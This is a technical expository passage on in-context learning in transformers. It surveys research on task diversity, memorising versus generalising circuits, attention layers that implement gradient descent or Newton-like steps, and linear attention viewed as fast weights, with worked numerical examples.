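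This reading also makes it harder to object that the model is "only selecting". Gradient descent selects one parameter setting from those the architecture allows, and the learner in Valiant's framework selects a program from those that could represent a class of concepts. If selecting from a fixed set of possibilities did not count as learning, training would not count either.

A defender of the selection view can reply that the model learns *which* task it faces but not *how* to do it. Someone who recognises a tune finds out which tune is playing, but does not learn to play it. Similarly, the model in the urn example finds out which urn is in use, but its knowledge of what the urns contain comes entirely from training.

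The difference between "which" and "how" is clear with only two urns, but it almost disappears with an urn for every possible mixture of colours, because identifying the urn then means finding out what it contains. It is therefore useful to test whether a network can handle a task that did not occur in its training, which researchers can do if they generate all the training data themselves.

### How varied the training tasks must be

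Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). In the simplest version of this problem, a hidden slope relates two quantities, and the model has to predict the second from the first after seeing some noisy examples. If the slope is 2.4, an input of 10 should give about 24. The experiments used inputs with several numbers, each with its own hidden coefficient. A task is one set of coefficients.

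Suppose a model was trained only on slopes 1 and 3, and the prompt contains examples with a slope of 2.4. A model that selects among known tasks will choose 3, because it fits the examples better than 1, and will predict 30 for an input of 10. More examples will only make it more confident in the slope of 3. A model that can estimate any slope will predict about 24.

Raventós and colleagues kept the total number of training sequences the same and varied how many tasks they came from. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian predictor that considers only the tasks in the training set. It did as well as possible on those tasks and could not solve new ones. When trained on many more tasks, it solved new ones too. In small transformers, the change came at about 2,900 tasks. Above that number, learning proceeded much as it would with an unlimited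 number of different tasks.

The low-diversity result fits the selection view very well, but the high-diversity result is a problem for the simplest version of that view, because the model solved tasks it had not trained on. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because the model departed from the best predictor for its training tasks. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), by Mao, Liu and colleagues, distinguishes "skill recognition", or choosing a known way of generating data, from "skill learning", or acquiring a new one. It classifies the theory of Xie and colleagues under recognition and the regression experiments under learning.

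Defenders of the selection view can still point out that every task in these experiments was a linear regression. Training taught the network how to fit a line, and the prompt supplied the points. That description is fair, but it also applies to a statistics program that fits a line to new data, which statisticians routinely say learns the coefficients. Mao and colleagues caution that most work of this kind uses transformers with fewer than six layers and trains them directly on examples of functions, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text.

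### When networks memorise and when they generalise

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied the change from one kind of behaviour to the other in linear regression, a classification task and a game with balls and urns. They compared transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the tasks in the training set, as in the table above. The generalising predictor considers every task the same source could have produced.

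With two colours and every mixture equally likely beforehand, the generalising predictor in effect adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count. After three red balls, it gives a 4/5 chance of another red, and after a hundred, 101/102. The memorising predictor, which is limited to urns A and B, gives 0.73 after three and never goes above 0.8. But it would do better than the generalising predictor if the balls came from A or B, because the contents of those urns are already built into it.

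In all three settings, the transformers behaved mostly like one predictor or the other. For a fixed amount of training, they moved from memorising to generalising as the tasks became more varied. When the tasks were moderately varied, a network first generalised to new tasks but lost much of that ability with more training.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both effects as a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training tasks but more complex, since it has to store every one of them. After *N* steps of training, they put the balance between the two at

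$$\log \frac{p(\text{memorising})}{p(\text{generalising})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. The last term is a penalty for that predictor's extra complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour. Early in training the penalty outweighs the first term, and the network generalises. As *N* grows, the first term can exceed the penalty, and the network then starts to memorise. A greater variety of tasks increases the penalty and so delays the switch to memorising.

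The researchers fitted only these three constants and did not examine the weights, yet the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions in linear regression. It did similarly well in the other two settings. However, they tested it only on sequences from the training tasks, and only in settings where two predictors are enough to describe almost everything a network does.

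This account treats training as Bayesian updating, in which the data gradually change how much weight a network gives to each strategy. It also removes much of the disagreement over whether in-context learning is Bayesian. A network that generalises is the best predictor for the wider source of its training tasks, though not for those tasks themselves. Raventós and colleagues had reported that, with enough variety in the training tasks, further training only brings a network closer to generalising, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that even then the network slowly drifts back towards memorising.

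People may respond to varied training much as transformers do. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same kind of rule-learning task. They measured how well each group applied the rule to new cases and recalled old ones. Changes in the diversity and redundancy of the training examples affected both groups very similarly. Dependence on varied training is therefore a weak reason to deny that in-context learning is learning.

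### The circuits behind each kind of behaviour

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy examined how a small network carries out each strategy. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In a simple weather model of this kind, rain might follow a rainy day 70% of the time, whatever the weather was before. The chains had ten states, and the researchers varied the number of different chains in the training data.

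The networks that generalised used an induction head, which is a pair of attention steps. The first step tags each state with the state before it. The second finds the earlier states whose tag matches the current state, and averages them. If today is rainy, and rain followed seven of the ten earlier rainy days in the sequence, the network predicts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. It can do this without stored knowledge of any particular chain.

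The networks that memorised used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector and averages these vectors over the whole sequence. A feed-forward part then combines the average, known as a task vector, with the current state to predict the next state.

The researchers tested this explanation by taking the task vector from a sequence that came from one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then made predictions that suited the first chain. The researchers also found that the vectors represented how probable each known chain was, not the frequencies of the pairs. In the urn example, that would correspond to storing the probabilities of A and B instead of the proportion of red balls. The prompt in these networks therefore sets a vector that picks out a chain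 stored in the weights, as the selection view describes.

The circuit a network ended up with depended on the number of chains in its training data. Below about 94, it memorised. Between about 94 and 7,000, it generalised first and would switch to memorising if training continued long enough. Above about 7,000, a threshold estimated by extrapolation, it would never memorise well enough to stop generalising. This upper threshold conflicts with the idea that networks always return to memorising eventually. However, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula similarly implies that the time before a network reverts can become infinite when there are enough tasks.

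The two thresholds have different causes. Nguyen and Reddy argued in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) that networks generalise because the generalising circuit develops faster than the memorising one, not because they run out of capacity to memorise. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this for the lower threshold. It roughly doubled when they slowed the development of the induction head, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the network the chain's identity. The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity, mainly in the part of the network that turns a task vector into predictions.

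The task recognition head is not limited to memorising, either. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that had this circuit but could not form an induction head. When they trained it on enough chains and made the task vector large enough, it learned to predict chains it had never seen. The vector then encoded how often each pair occurred in the sequence, and the rest of the network used those frequencies to make the prediction. Finding a task vector in a large language model is therefore not enough to show that the model is choosing among tasks from its training. Researchers would also have to determine whether the vector identifies one of those tasks or describes a new one.

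## The view that the forward pass runs a learning algorithm

A network that solves tasks that were not in its training data must have some general way of working out answers from examples. Many researchers think this is a learning algorithm. In their view, training stores the algorithm in the weights, and the model runs it during the forward pass, when the layers turn a prompt into a prediction. The weights are then like a program's code, and the activations hold what the program computes from its data.

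### Networks with fixed weights before transformers

The idea is thirty years older than GPT-3. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent network (one that feeds some of its signals back into itself) can approximate the learning of another network while its own weights stay fixed. Their theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time. They demonstrated it by converting a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, into one with fixed weights.

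The conversion treats a weight as a signal. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and after each example it adds a correction equal to the step size times the error times the input. The correction depends only on the old *w*, the input and the right answer, so a second network can compute it and feed the new *w* back to itself for the next example. In the second network, *w* is an activation that still changes, and the weights encode only the rule for changing it. *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), by the same researchers, describes this as an equivalence between learning algorithms and dynamic systems whose equations have fixed coefficients.

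Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, compared the signals in the loops to short-term memory and the functions of conventional networks to long-term memory. *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (2010) points out that a fixed-weight network can learn even if its weights are on 35-millimetre film.

Cotter and Conwell concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without any change in its synaptic weights. This is awkward for definitions that require connections to change, because two networks could give nearly the same answers after the same examples, yet only one would count as having learned. Someone who defines learning by its mechanism can accept that result, but not all neuroscientists limit learning to synaptic change. In *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, Tyulmankov (2024) says most researchers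 consider long-lasting synaptic change the main mechanism of animal learning, but also discusses mechanisms that work alongside it or "even in lieu of" it.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell reported that training can find such weights. They trained recurrent networks on many functions, supplying the correct output for each input along with the next input. The trained networks then learned new functions from examples with their weights fixed.

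Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extended this to rewards in 2018, in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. Their tasks included bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. After training on many such problems, a network whose weights were then fixed could try the machines in a new problem and come to favour the better one. The researchers proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex works in a similar way.

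### Transformers that fit linear functions

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learn new tasks from examples or only recall old ones. They trained small transformers from scratch on nothing but numerical examples.

The examples in each prompt came from a linear function with 20 inputs and a coefficient for each. The researchers drew new coefficients at random for every prompt and hid them from the model, which had to predict each output from the preceding examples. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and it was trained on 32 million different functions. On the researchers' error scale, always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

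The natural comparison is least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear function, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the total squared error. With 20 unknown coefficients and no noise, least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorised functions can't explain this result. Even if the model had stored all 32 million sets of coefficients and always picked the best one, its error would have been about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 sets in training, the best of those would have given an error of about 0.5, but the model still did nearly as well. This agrees with the task-diversity study by Raventós and colleagues, in which transformers began to solve new regression tasks once the training tasks were varied enough.

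They also trained separate transformers on other kinds of function, again with 20 inputs:

| Kind of function | Examples in the prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear, with only 3 coefficients that matter | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, which favours solutions with few coefficients) |
| Decision tree with four levels of yes-or-no questions | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, which combines many small trees) |
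| Small neural network | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same design, trained on the examples) |

The decision-tree comparison overstates the transformer's advantage, because the trees depended only on the sign of each input. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs, its error fell to 0.31, still well above the transformer's.

The model for linear functions was also accurate on some prompts unlike those in its training. When all the examples came from one region of the input space and the question from another, its error after 40 examples was only 0.004. A method that copied the answers of similar examples would have done much worse. But when the researchers tripled the size of the inputs, the error rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Least squares would still have made no error, so the transformer had learned a method that works well mainly on inputs about as large as those in its training.

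### Which algorithm the network resembles

Several algorithms can fit a linear function, and with plenty of clean data they all give the same answer. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) therefore looked at cases in which the algorithms give different answers, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*

One such case is a prompt with too few examples to determine the coefficients. If the inputs are 1 and 1 and the output is 2, the coefficients could be 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, or infinitely many other pairs. Least squares, in its usual form, gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, here 1 and 1. When a 16-layer transformer trained on functions with eight inputs was given too few examples, its predictions stayed very close to those of least squares, and much further from those of methods that average the nearest examples or take a single gradient step.

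Noise provides another test. When measurements are unreliable, a good method should not follow them too closely. Ridge regression holds the coefficients back by a penalty λ. For a line through the origin with slope *w*, it gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}$$

The two examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie exactly on a line of slope 2. The numerator is 1×2 + 2×4 = 10, and the sum of squares in the denominator is 1 + 4 = 5. With λ = 0, the formula is ordinary least squares and gives a slope of 10/5 = 2. With λ = 1, it gives 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67.

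In theory, the best λ for ridge regression is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true coefficients. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on data with different amounts of noise and found that this λ best described each model's predictions. Ridge regression with this λ also gives the best Bayesian prediction for these tasks, so the same behaviour can count both as Bayesian inference and as a learning algorithm.

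The match also depended on the network's size. A one-layer transformer was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

A transformer could match an algorithm's predictions but compute them differently, so Akyürek and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to read quantities out of the transformer's activations. On problems with four inputs, a probe could recover the sums of inputs times outputs (the 10 in the example above) at about layer 7, and the fitted coefficients at about layer 12. A calculation by hand would produce them in the same order. Probes did much worse on a transformer trained with coefficients that never changed, which didn't need to work them out from the prompt. This is good evidence that the activations contain the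 information, but a probe cannot show that the transformer uses it to make the prediction.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a more exact account of the computation. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value directly by the dot product of its key with the query. For a suitable choice of weights, they proved, one layer of linear attention does the same thing as one step of gradient descent.

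The proof is short when there is only one input. Suppose the aim is to fit *y* = *wx* to some examples by reducing half the summed squared error:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

A gradient step of size η from a starting weight $w_0$ changes the weight by $\Delta w = \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

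$$(w_0 + \Delta w)\,x_q = w_0 x_q + \sum_i \underbrace{\eta\,(y_i - w_0 x_i)}_{\text{value}}\;\underbrace{x_i}_{\text{key}}\;\underbrace{x_q}_{\text{query}}$$

The sum on the right is linear attention. Each example's key is its input, its value is its remaining error times the step size, and the query is the new input. The layer can compute the prediction that the new weight would give without computing the weight itself.

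If each token holds a pair (*x*, *y*), fixed matrices can produce these quantities:

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key and query matrices keep *x* and discard *y*. The value matrix produces $w_0x - y$, the error with its sign reversed, and an output matrix multiplies the result by η. The matrix entries don't depend on the examples, so the same layer can fit any slope. The reversed sign lets the layer subtract from each example's *y* the part that the step has just explained. For the new input, the layer accumulates the negative of the prediction, and the network reverses the sign at the end.

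For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), let the starting weight be 0, the step size 0.1 and the new input 3. The true answer is 6. Gradient descent starts with a gradient of −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10, so the weight rises to 1.0 and the prediction is 3.0. Linear attention multiplies each *y* by the product of its own *x* with 3, adds up the results and multiplies by the step size:

$$0.1 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 0.1 \times (6 + 24) = 3.0$$

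A second layer with the same matrices takes a second step. The first layer has reduced the examples' *y* values from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the part that a slope of 1.0 leaves unexplained. The second layer therefore adds 0.1 × (1×1×3 + 2×2×3) = 1.5 to the prediction.

| | *y* left in the first example | *y* left in the second example | Prediction for 3 | Matching weight in gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
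| Before any layer | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| After three layers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

The weights in the last column appear nowhere in the network. A researcher can recover them by dividing the prediction by the input.

The step size works better for some data than for others. If the examples were (3, 6) and (6, 12), which lie on the same line, the first step would take the weight to 0.1 × (18 + 72) = 9, far beyond the true slope of 2. A network that runs this algorithm with a fixed step size should therefore fail on unusually large inputs.

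### What training produced

To find out whether training arrives at this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random functions with ten inputs, using ten examples per prompt. Its predictions almost exactly matched one gradient step with the best fixed step size. After a correction for scale, the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones, and a network with weights halfway between the two performed just as well. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and gradient descent made equally large errors. The similarity in weights makes this stronger evidence than matching predictions alone.

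Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched GD++, a variant that also rescales the inputs at each step so that one step size suits them all.

Real transformers use softmax, and a single softmax layer could not match a gradient step. Softmax produces only positive shares, so even an irrelevant example adds something to the result. A second attention head (a parallel copy of the attention step with its own matrices) can subtract most of this unwanted part. Larger models with softmax came fairly close to gradient descent, though not as close as models without softmax.

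The construction also requires each token to contain both an input and its output, but a text would present them one after the other. When the researchers separated them, a two-layer model learned to copy each output next to its input in the first layer, which needed softmax. The model then matched one gradient step instead of two.

### Proofs that training can find the solution

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied one layer of linear attention trained on random linear functions with normally distributed inputs. They proved that the weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Experiments alone can't establish this, because training might have missed a better solution. Preconditioned gradient descent uses different step sizes for different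 directions in the input. This helps when some inputs vary much more than others, because a step small enough for the inputs that vary most would be far too small for the rest.

For deeper networks, they proved only that certain weights that implement one such step per layer are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. A critical point need not be the best solution. In experiments with three layers, the loss at these points was close to zero.

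Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient descent brings a single layer to the best solution, given suitable starting weights, unlimited training data and infinitely small steps. Practical training is less certain. Garg and colleagues often saw no progress for a long period before the error suddenly dropped, and with 50 inputs their model hardly improved at all unless they began with easier functions.

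Zhang and colleagues also worked out what the trained layer does with new data. It can fit coefficients of any size, and if the true relation is not linear, it approaches the best linear approximation. But its step size is a compromise that suits the prompts in its training. When the *d* inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1, and every training prompt contains *N* examples, the prediction after a very long prompt is

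$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{N}{N + d + 1}\; y_{\text{true}}$$

With ten inputs and ten examples per training prompt, this is 10/21 of the right answer, or about 48%, no matter how many examples the user supplies. With 1,000 examples per training prompt, it is about 99%. If a user triples all the inputs, the prediction is about nine times too large, because the variance of the inputs rises ninefold and the layer does not adjust for it.

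So the single layer runs a learning algorithm, but a poor one by textbook statistical standards. It also doesn't meet the requirement in Valiant's framework that a learner succeed on any distribution of examples. Zhang and colleagues used a weaker definition, which fixes the distribution and allows some permanent error. They found that larger transformers with softmax were more robust to changes in the inputs, especially after training on varied inputs.

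The solutions can also differ from textbook algorithms. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) analysed a two-layer linear transformer with the same weights in both layers, on functions with two inputs. With fewer than 15 examples per prompt, the best weights only rescale the gradient. With 15 or more, they also rotate it, so the network steps slightly to one side of the steepest direction.

### Faster methods than gradient descent

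Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deeper transformers improve too fast to be using gradient descent. They proposed a closer match in Iterative Newton, a method that avoids division by improving an estimate *M* of one divided by the sum of squares, $S = \sum_i x_i^2$:

$$M_{\text{new}} = 2M - M S M, \qquad w = M \sum_i x_i y_i$$

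For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), *S* is 5 and the correct *M* is 0.2. The table compares the two methods when both start from the slope of 1.0 that gradient descent reached after one step.

| Estimate | Prediction for 3, gradient descent | Prediction for 3, Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5 | 5.8125 | 5.9999 |

In this example, each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error, while each step of Iterative Newton squares it, with the error measured as a fraction of the true answer. Gradient descent would need 16 steps to match the fifth Newton estimate.

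Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on functions with 20 inputs, as Garg and colleagues had done, and fitted a separate output step to each layer to see what the model could predict at that point. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The gap between the transformer and gradient descent was clearest when half the directions in the input had 100 times the variance of the other half. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still did well with its 12 layers. They also proved that a transformer with *k* + 8 layers can carry out *k* Newton iterations.

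They did not conclude that the network runs Iterative Newton in particular, because another fast method matched its progress. In 2024, *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* showed that a variant of gradient descent can behave like Newton's method, so the two accounts disagree partly about what to call the algorithm. The difference hardly matters for the question of learning, since both methods start with a poor fit to the examples and improve it step by step.

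Fu and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and found that they learned linear functions less well than transformers did. The LSTMs relied more on recent examples than on earlier ones, perhaps because an LSTM has to compress all the examples into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access every example.

### Beyond linear functions

An attention layer that fits only linear functions can still handle curves if an earlier layer transforms the input. For instance, if the feed-forward part turns *x* into the pair (*x*, *x*²), a linear function of the pair can describe a parabola. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a feed-forward part followed by linear attention can take a gradient step on the transformed inputs. They trained a model of this kind on sine waves of varying height and position. Given ten points from a new wave, the model predicted the rest much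 as a neural network does after one gradient step on its last layer.

Later work has covered more kinds of tasks. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) extended the faster methods to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a category instead of a quantity. *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025) extended the proofs to nonlinear functions. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposed that transformers with softmax use kernel gradient descent, in which each example affects the prediction according to its similarity to the new case. Softmax contributes to the algorithm in this account, although it was an obstacle in the original construction.

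Some algorithms in these networks don't use gradients. Induction heads, for example, learn the probabilities in a Markov chain by counting. The claim that a forward pass can run a learning algorithm therefore doesn't depend on the algorithm being gradient descent.

### Running an algorithm and learning

Supporters of this view infer that the model learns in the same sense as a statistics program that fits a line to new data, because it carries out the same steps on the same data and reaches the same answer, even though the result is in its activations. Von Oswald and colleagues described training as learning to learn and called the trained networks mesa-optimisers, meaning networks that have come to run their own optimisation process.

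This argument is strongest for deep networks, because each layer works on the errors that the previous one left. A single layer's gradient step is only a weighted sum of the examples' outputs, so it can't do this. Von Oswald and colleagues pointed out that the step is equally a form of kernel smoothing, a method that averages known outputs by similarity. Calling it gradient descent is correct but makes it sound more elaborate than it is.

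The view also implies that freezing the weights fixes how the model learns slopes, although it can still learn a new slope from each prompt. The layer with the badly chosen step size will keep making the same mistake in every session, however many large inputs it receives, because only further training could change the step size.

The regression models are a special case, however, because they were trained only to learn from examples. The examples in each prompt all followed one new function, so a model could reduce its error only by using them. A language model, by contrast, trains on ordinary text and can often predict the next word from facts and phrases stored in its weights. The regression experiments show that a transformer with fixed weights can run a learning algorithm, and that gradient descent can produce such a transformer. Determining whether training on text also produces one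 requires evidence from language models themselves.

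## The view that attention's memory is a set of fast weights

In the regression experiments, the linear attention layers gave the same prediction that an updated weight would have given, but the network never computed that weight explicitly. Doing the same sums in a different order produces the weight as a matrix, which the network updates at each token and applies to later tokens. Some researchers call the numbers in this matrix fast weights and the ordinary parameters slow weights. In their view, a frozen model of this kind still has weights that change as it reads, so it learns in a fairly literal sense.

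### Networks that write weights for other networks

In most neural networks, only the activations vary after training. Several researchers in the 1980s considered this a limitation. In 1981, Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that a connection's strength is the product of a slow part, which doesn't depend on context, and a fast part, which does. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut (1987) gave each connection two weights that they added together and trained at different rates. But as Irie and Gershman point out, gradient descent trained both sets of weights in the same way. None of these networks learned to change its own fast weights.

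In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a pair of networks, one slow and one fast. Ordinary training sets the slow network's weights. For each input, the slow network then computes changes to the fast network's weights. Researchers now call this design a fast weight programmer, because weights determine what a network computes much as a program determines what a computer does.

A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, far too many for another network to produce one by one. Schmidhuber solved this with the outer product of two vectors, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, so two lists of 1,000 numbers can specify a change to all million weights. Older associative memories had used the same arithmetic to link patterns that their designers supplied, whereas in Schmidhuber's system training determined which patterns the slow network produced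 and linked.

Thirty years later, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that linear attention performs the same computation, apart from a scaling step. In a transformer, the patterns are the keys and values.

### From attention to a matrix

Written as a formula, the output of linear attention for token *t* is

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^{\top} q_t)$$

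The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

$$y_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q_t = W_t\, q_t$$

Each $v_i k_i^{\top}$ is an outer product. The model no longer needs the separate keys and values, only their sum $W_t$, which it can update with each token:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

For each token, the model uses its slow weights to compute a key, a value and a query. It adds the outer product of the value and key to the matrix, then multiplies the matrix by the query.

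Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1), and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value (2, 4). The matrix is then

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The query (1, 0) picks out the first column, (3, 1), which is the first value. Attention over the two stored pairs gives the same result, 1 × (3, 1) + 0 × (2, 4) = (3, 1). The four numbers in the matrix also work like the weights of any other layer, since each sets how strongly one entry of the input affects one entry of the output.

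This equivalence is a little surprising, because the list of keys and values grows with the text while the matrix stays the same size. Irie and Gershman conclude that the growing list is useful only because of the softmax, since without it a list of any length can do no more than the matrix. Practical versions of linear attention often pass the keys and queries through a simple function to recover some of what the softmax did, and the same derivation works for them.

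The matrix's fixed size limits how much it can hold. It can recall every value exactly only if the keys are at right angles to each other, meaning their dot products are zero. With 128 entries per key, at most 128 keys can meet this condition. Suppose the model stores the number 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the keys is 0.6, so a query with (1, 0) returns 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6 instead of 3.

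Interference of this kind can ruin a model's recall. In *LoLA*, McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that combined linear attention with a short window of ordinary attention. In texts of about 4,000 tokens, it found a hidden pass-key only 0.6% of the time. When they kept the same parameters but moved the pairs that the matrix recalled worst into a small separate cache, accuracy rose to 97.4%, so the failures came from the memory.

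### Correcting a stored value

Adding also makes it hard to replace old information. Schlag and colleagues therefore adopted the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published in 1960 as a way to train simple networks. The model first looks up what the matrix recalls for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value, here called $e_t$:

$$e_t = v_t - W_{t-1}k_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,e_t\,k_t^{\top}$$

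For each token, the slow weights compute a number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, that sets how much of the difference the model writes.

Suppose the model stores 3 under a key of length 1, then 5 under the same key, and then looks up that key. In the table, $\beta_t$ is 1.

| Memory | Recalled after the first token | Recalled after the second token |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix with the additive rule | 3 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
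| Matrix with the delta rule | 0 + (3 − 0) = 3 | 3 + (5 − 3) = 5 |
| Softmax attention over a cache | 3 | ½ × 3 + ½ × 5 = 4 |

The additive rule returns a number that the model never stored. The delta rule replaces 3 with 5 and leaves unchanged whatever the matrix holds under keys at right angles to this one. With $\beta_t$ = ½ for the second token, the delta rule would move the stored value only halfway, to 4. Softmax attention gives the two identical keys equal weight and returns the mean of their values, which is also 4. Early linear transformers would have returned 4 too, because they divided the result by the total strength of the matches. Later designs dropped this division because it made training unstable.

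*Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) compared the three kinds of memory in small language models with 44 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The ordinary transformer scored 34.1, the additive rule 38.3 and the delta rule 35.2, so correcting errors closed about three quarters of the gap between the additive rule and the transformer.

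The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. Half the squared error in what the matrix recalls, and its gradient, are

$$L(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert v_t - W k_t\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla L(W) = -(v_t - W k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

A step of size $\beta_t$ against this gradient gives exactly the update above. Von Oswald and colleagues needed particular slow weights to make a layer perform gradient descent, but a delta-rule layer takes a gradient step at every token whatever its slow weights are, because the step is part of the architecture.

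However, this step trains the matrix to link two internal vectors, which is not the same as learning a task. With the prompt "sea: mer; bread: pain; milk:", the error falls when the matrix returns the right value for a key. Whether that helps the model find "lait" depends on which keys and values the slow weights produce. Training has to make them useful for the task, and Irie and Gershman argue that ordinary text is well suited to this because a model that predicts the next token soon receives the real one as input. This gives it continual feedback on its errors, which it can learn to use.

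They also suggest that training slow weights corresponds to evolution, and changes in fast weights to learning in a brain. On this analogy, freezing the slow weights would be like fixing an animal's genes, which doesn't stop the animal from learning. But the analogy depends on the model having fast weights, and most language models still rely at least partly on softmax attention, which has no fast-weight matrix.

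### Whether a key-value cache counts

Schlag and colleagues call the keys and values in an ordinary transformer's cache "immutable pairs" because the model adds new pairs but never revises old ones, so the 3 stays in the cache after the 5 is added.

Softmax attention can still make the correction when it reads from memory, rather than when it writes, as a delta-rule layer does. In a real transformer, the two keys usually differ because different text precedes them, so a query can match the newer one better. If the newer key scores 2 points higher, the older and newer values get shares of about 0.12 and 0.88, and attention returns 4.76.

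*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) describes both kinds of memory as ways of solving the same regression problem. Given the keys and values so far, the layer has to find a function that maps each key to its value, and then apply that function to the query.

| Layer | How it fits the function | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | One gradient step on all pairs together, starting from zero | A matrix of fixed size |
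| Delta rule | One gradient step per token, on the newest pair | A matrix of fixed size |
| Softmax attention | A new weighted average for every query | All the keys and values |

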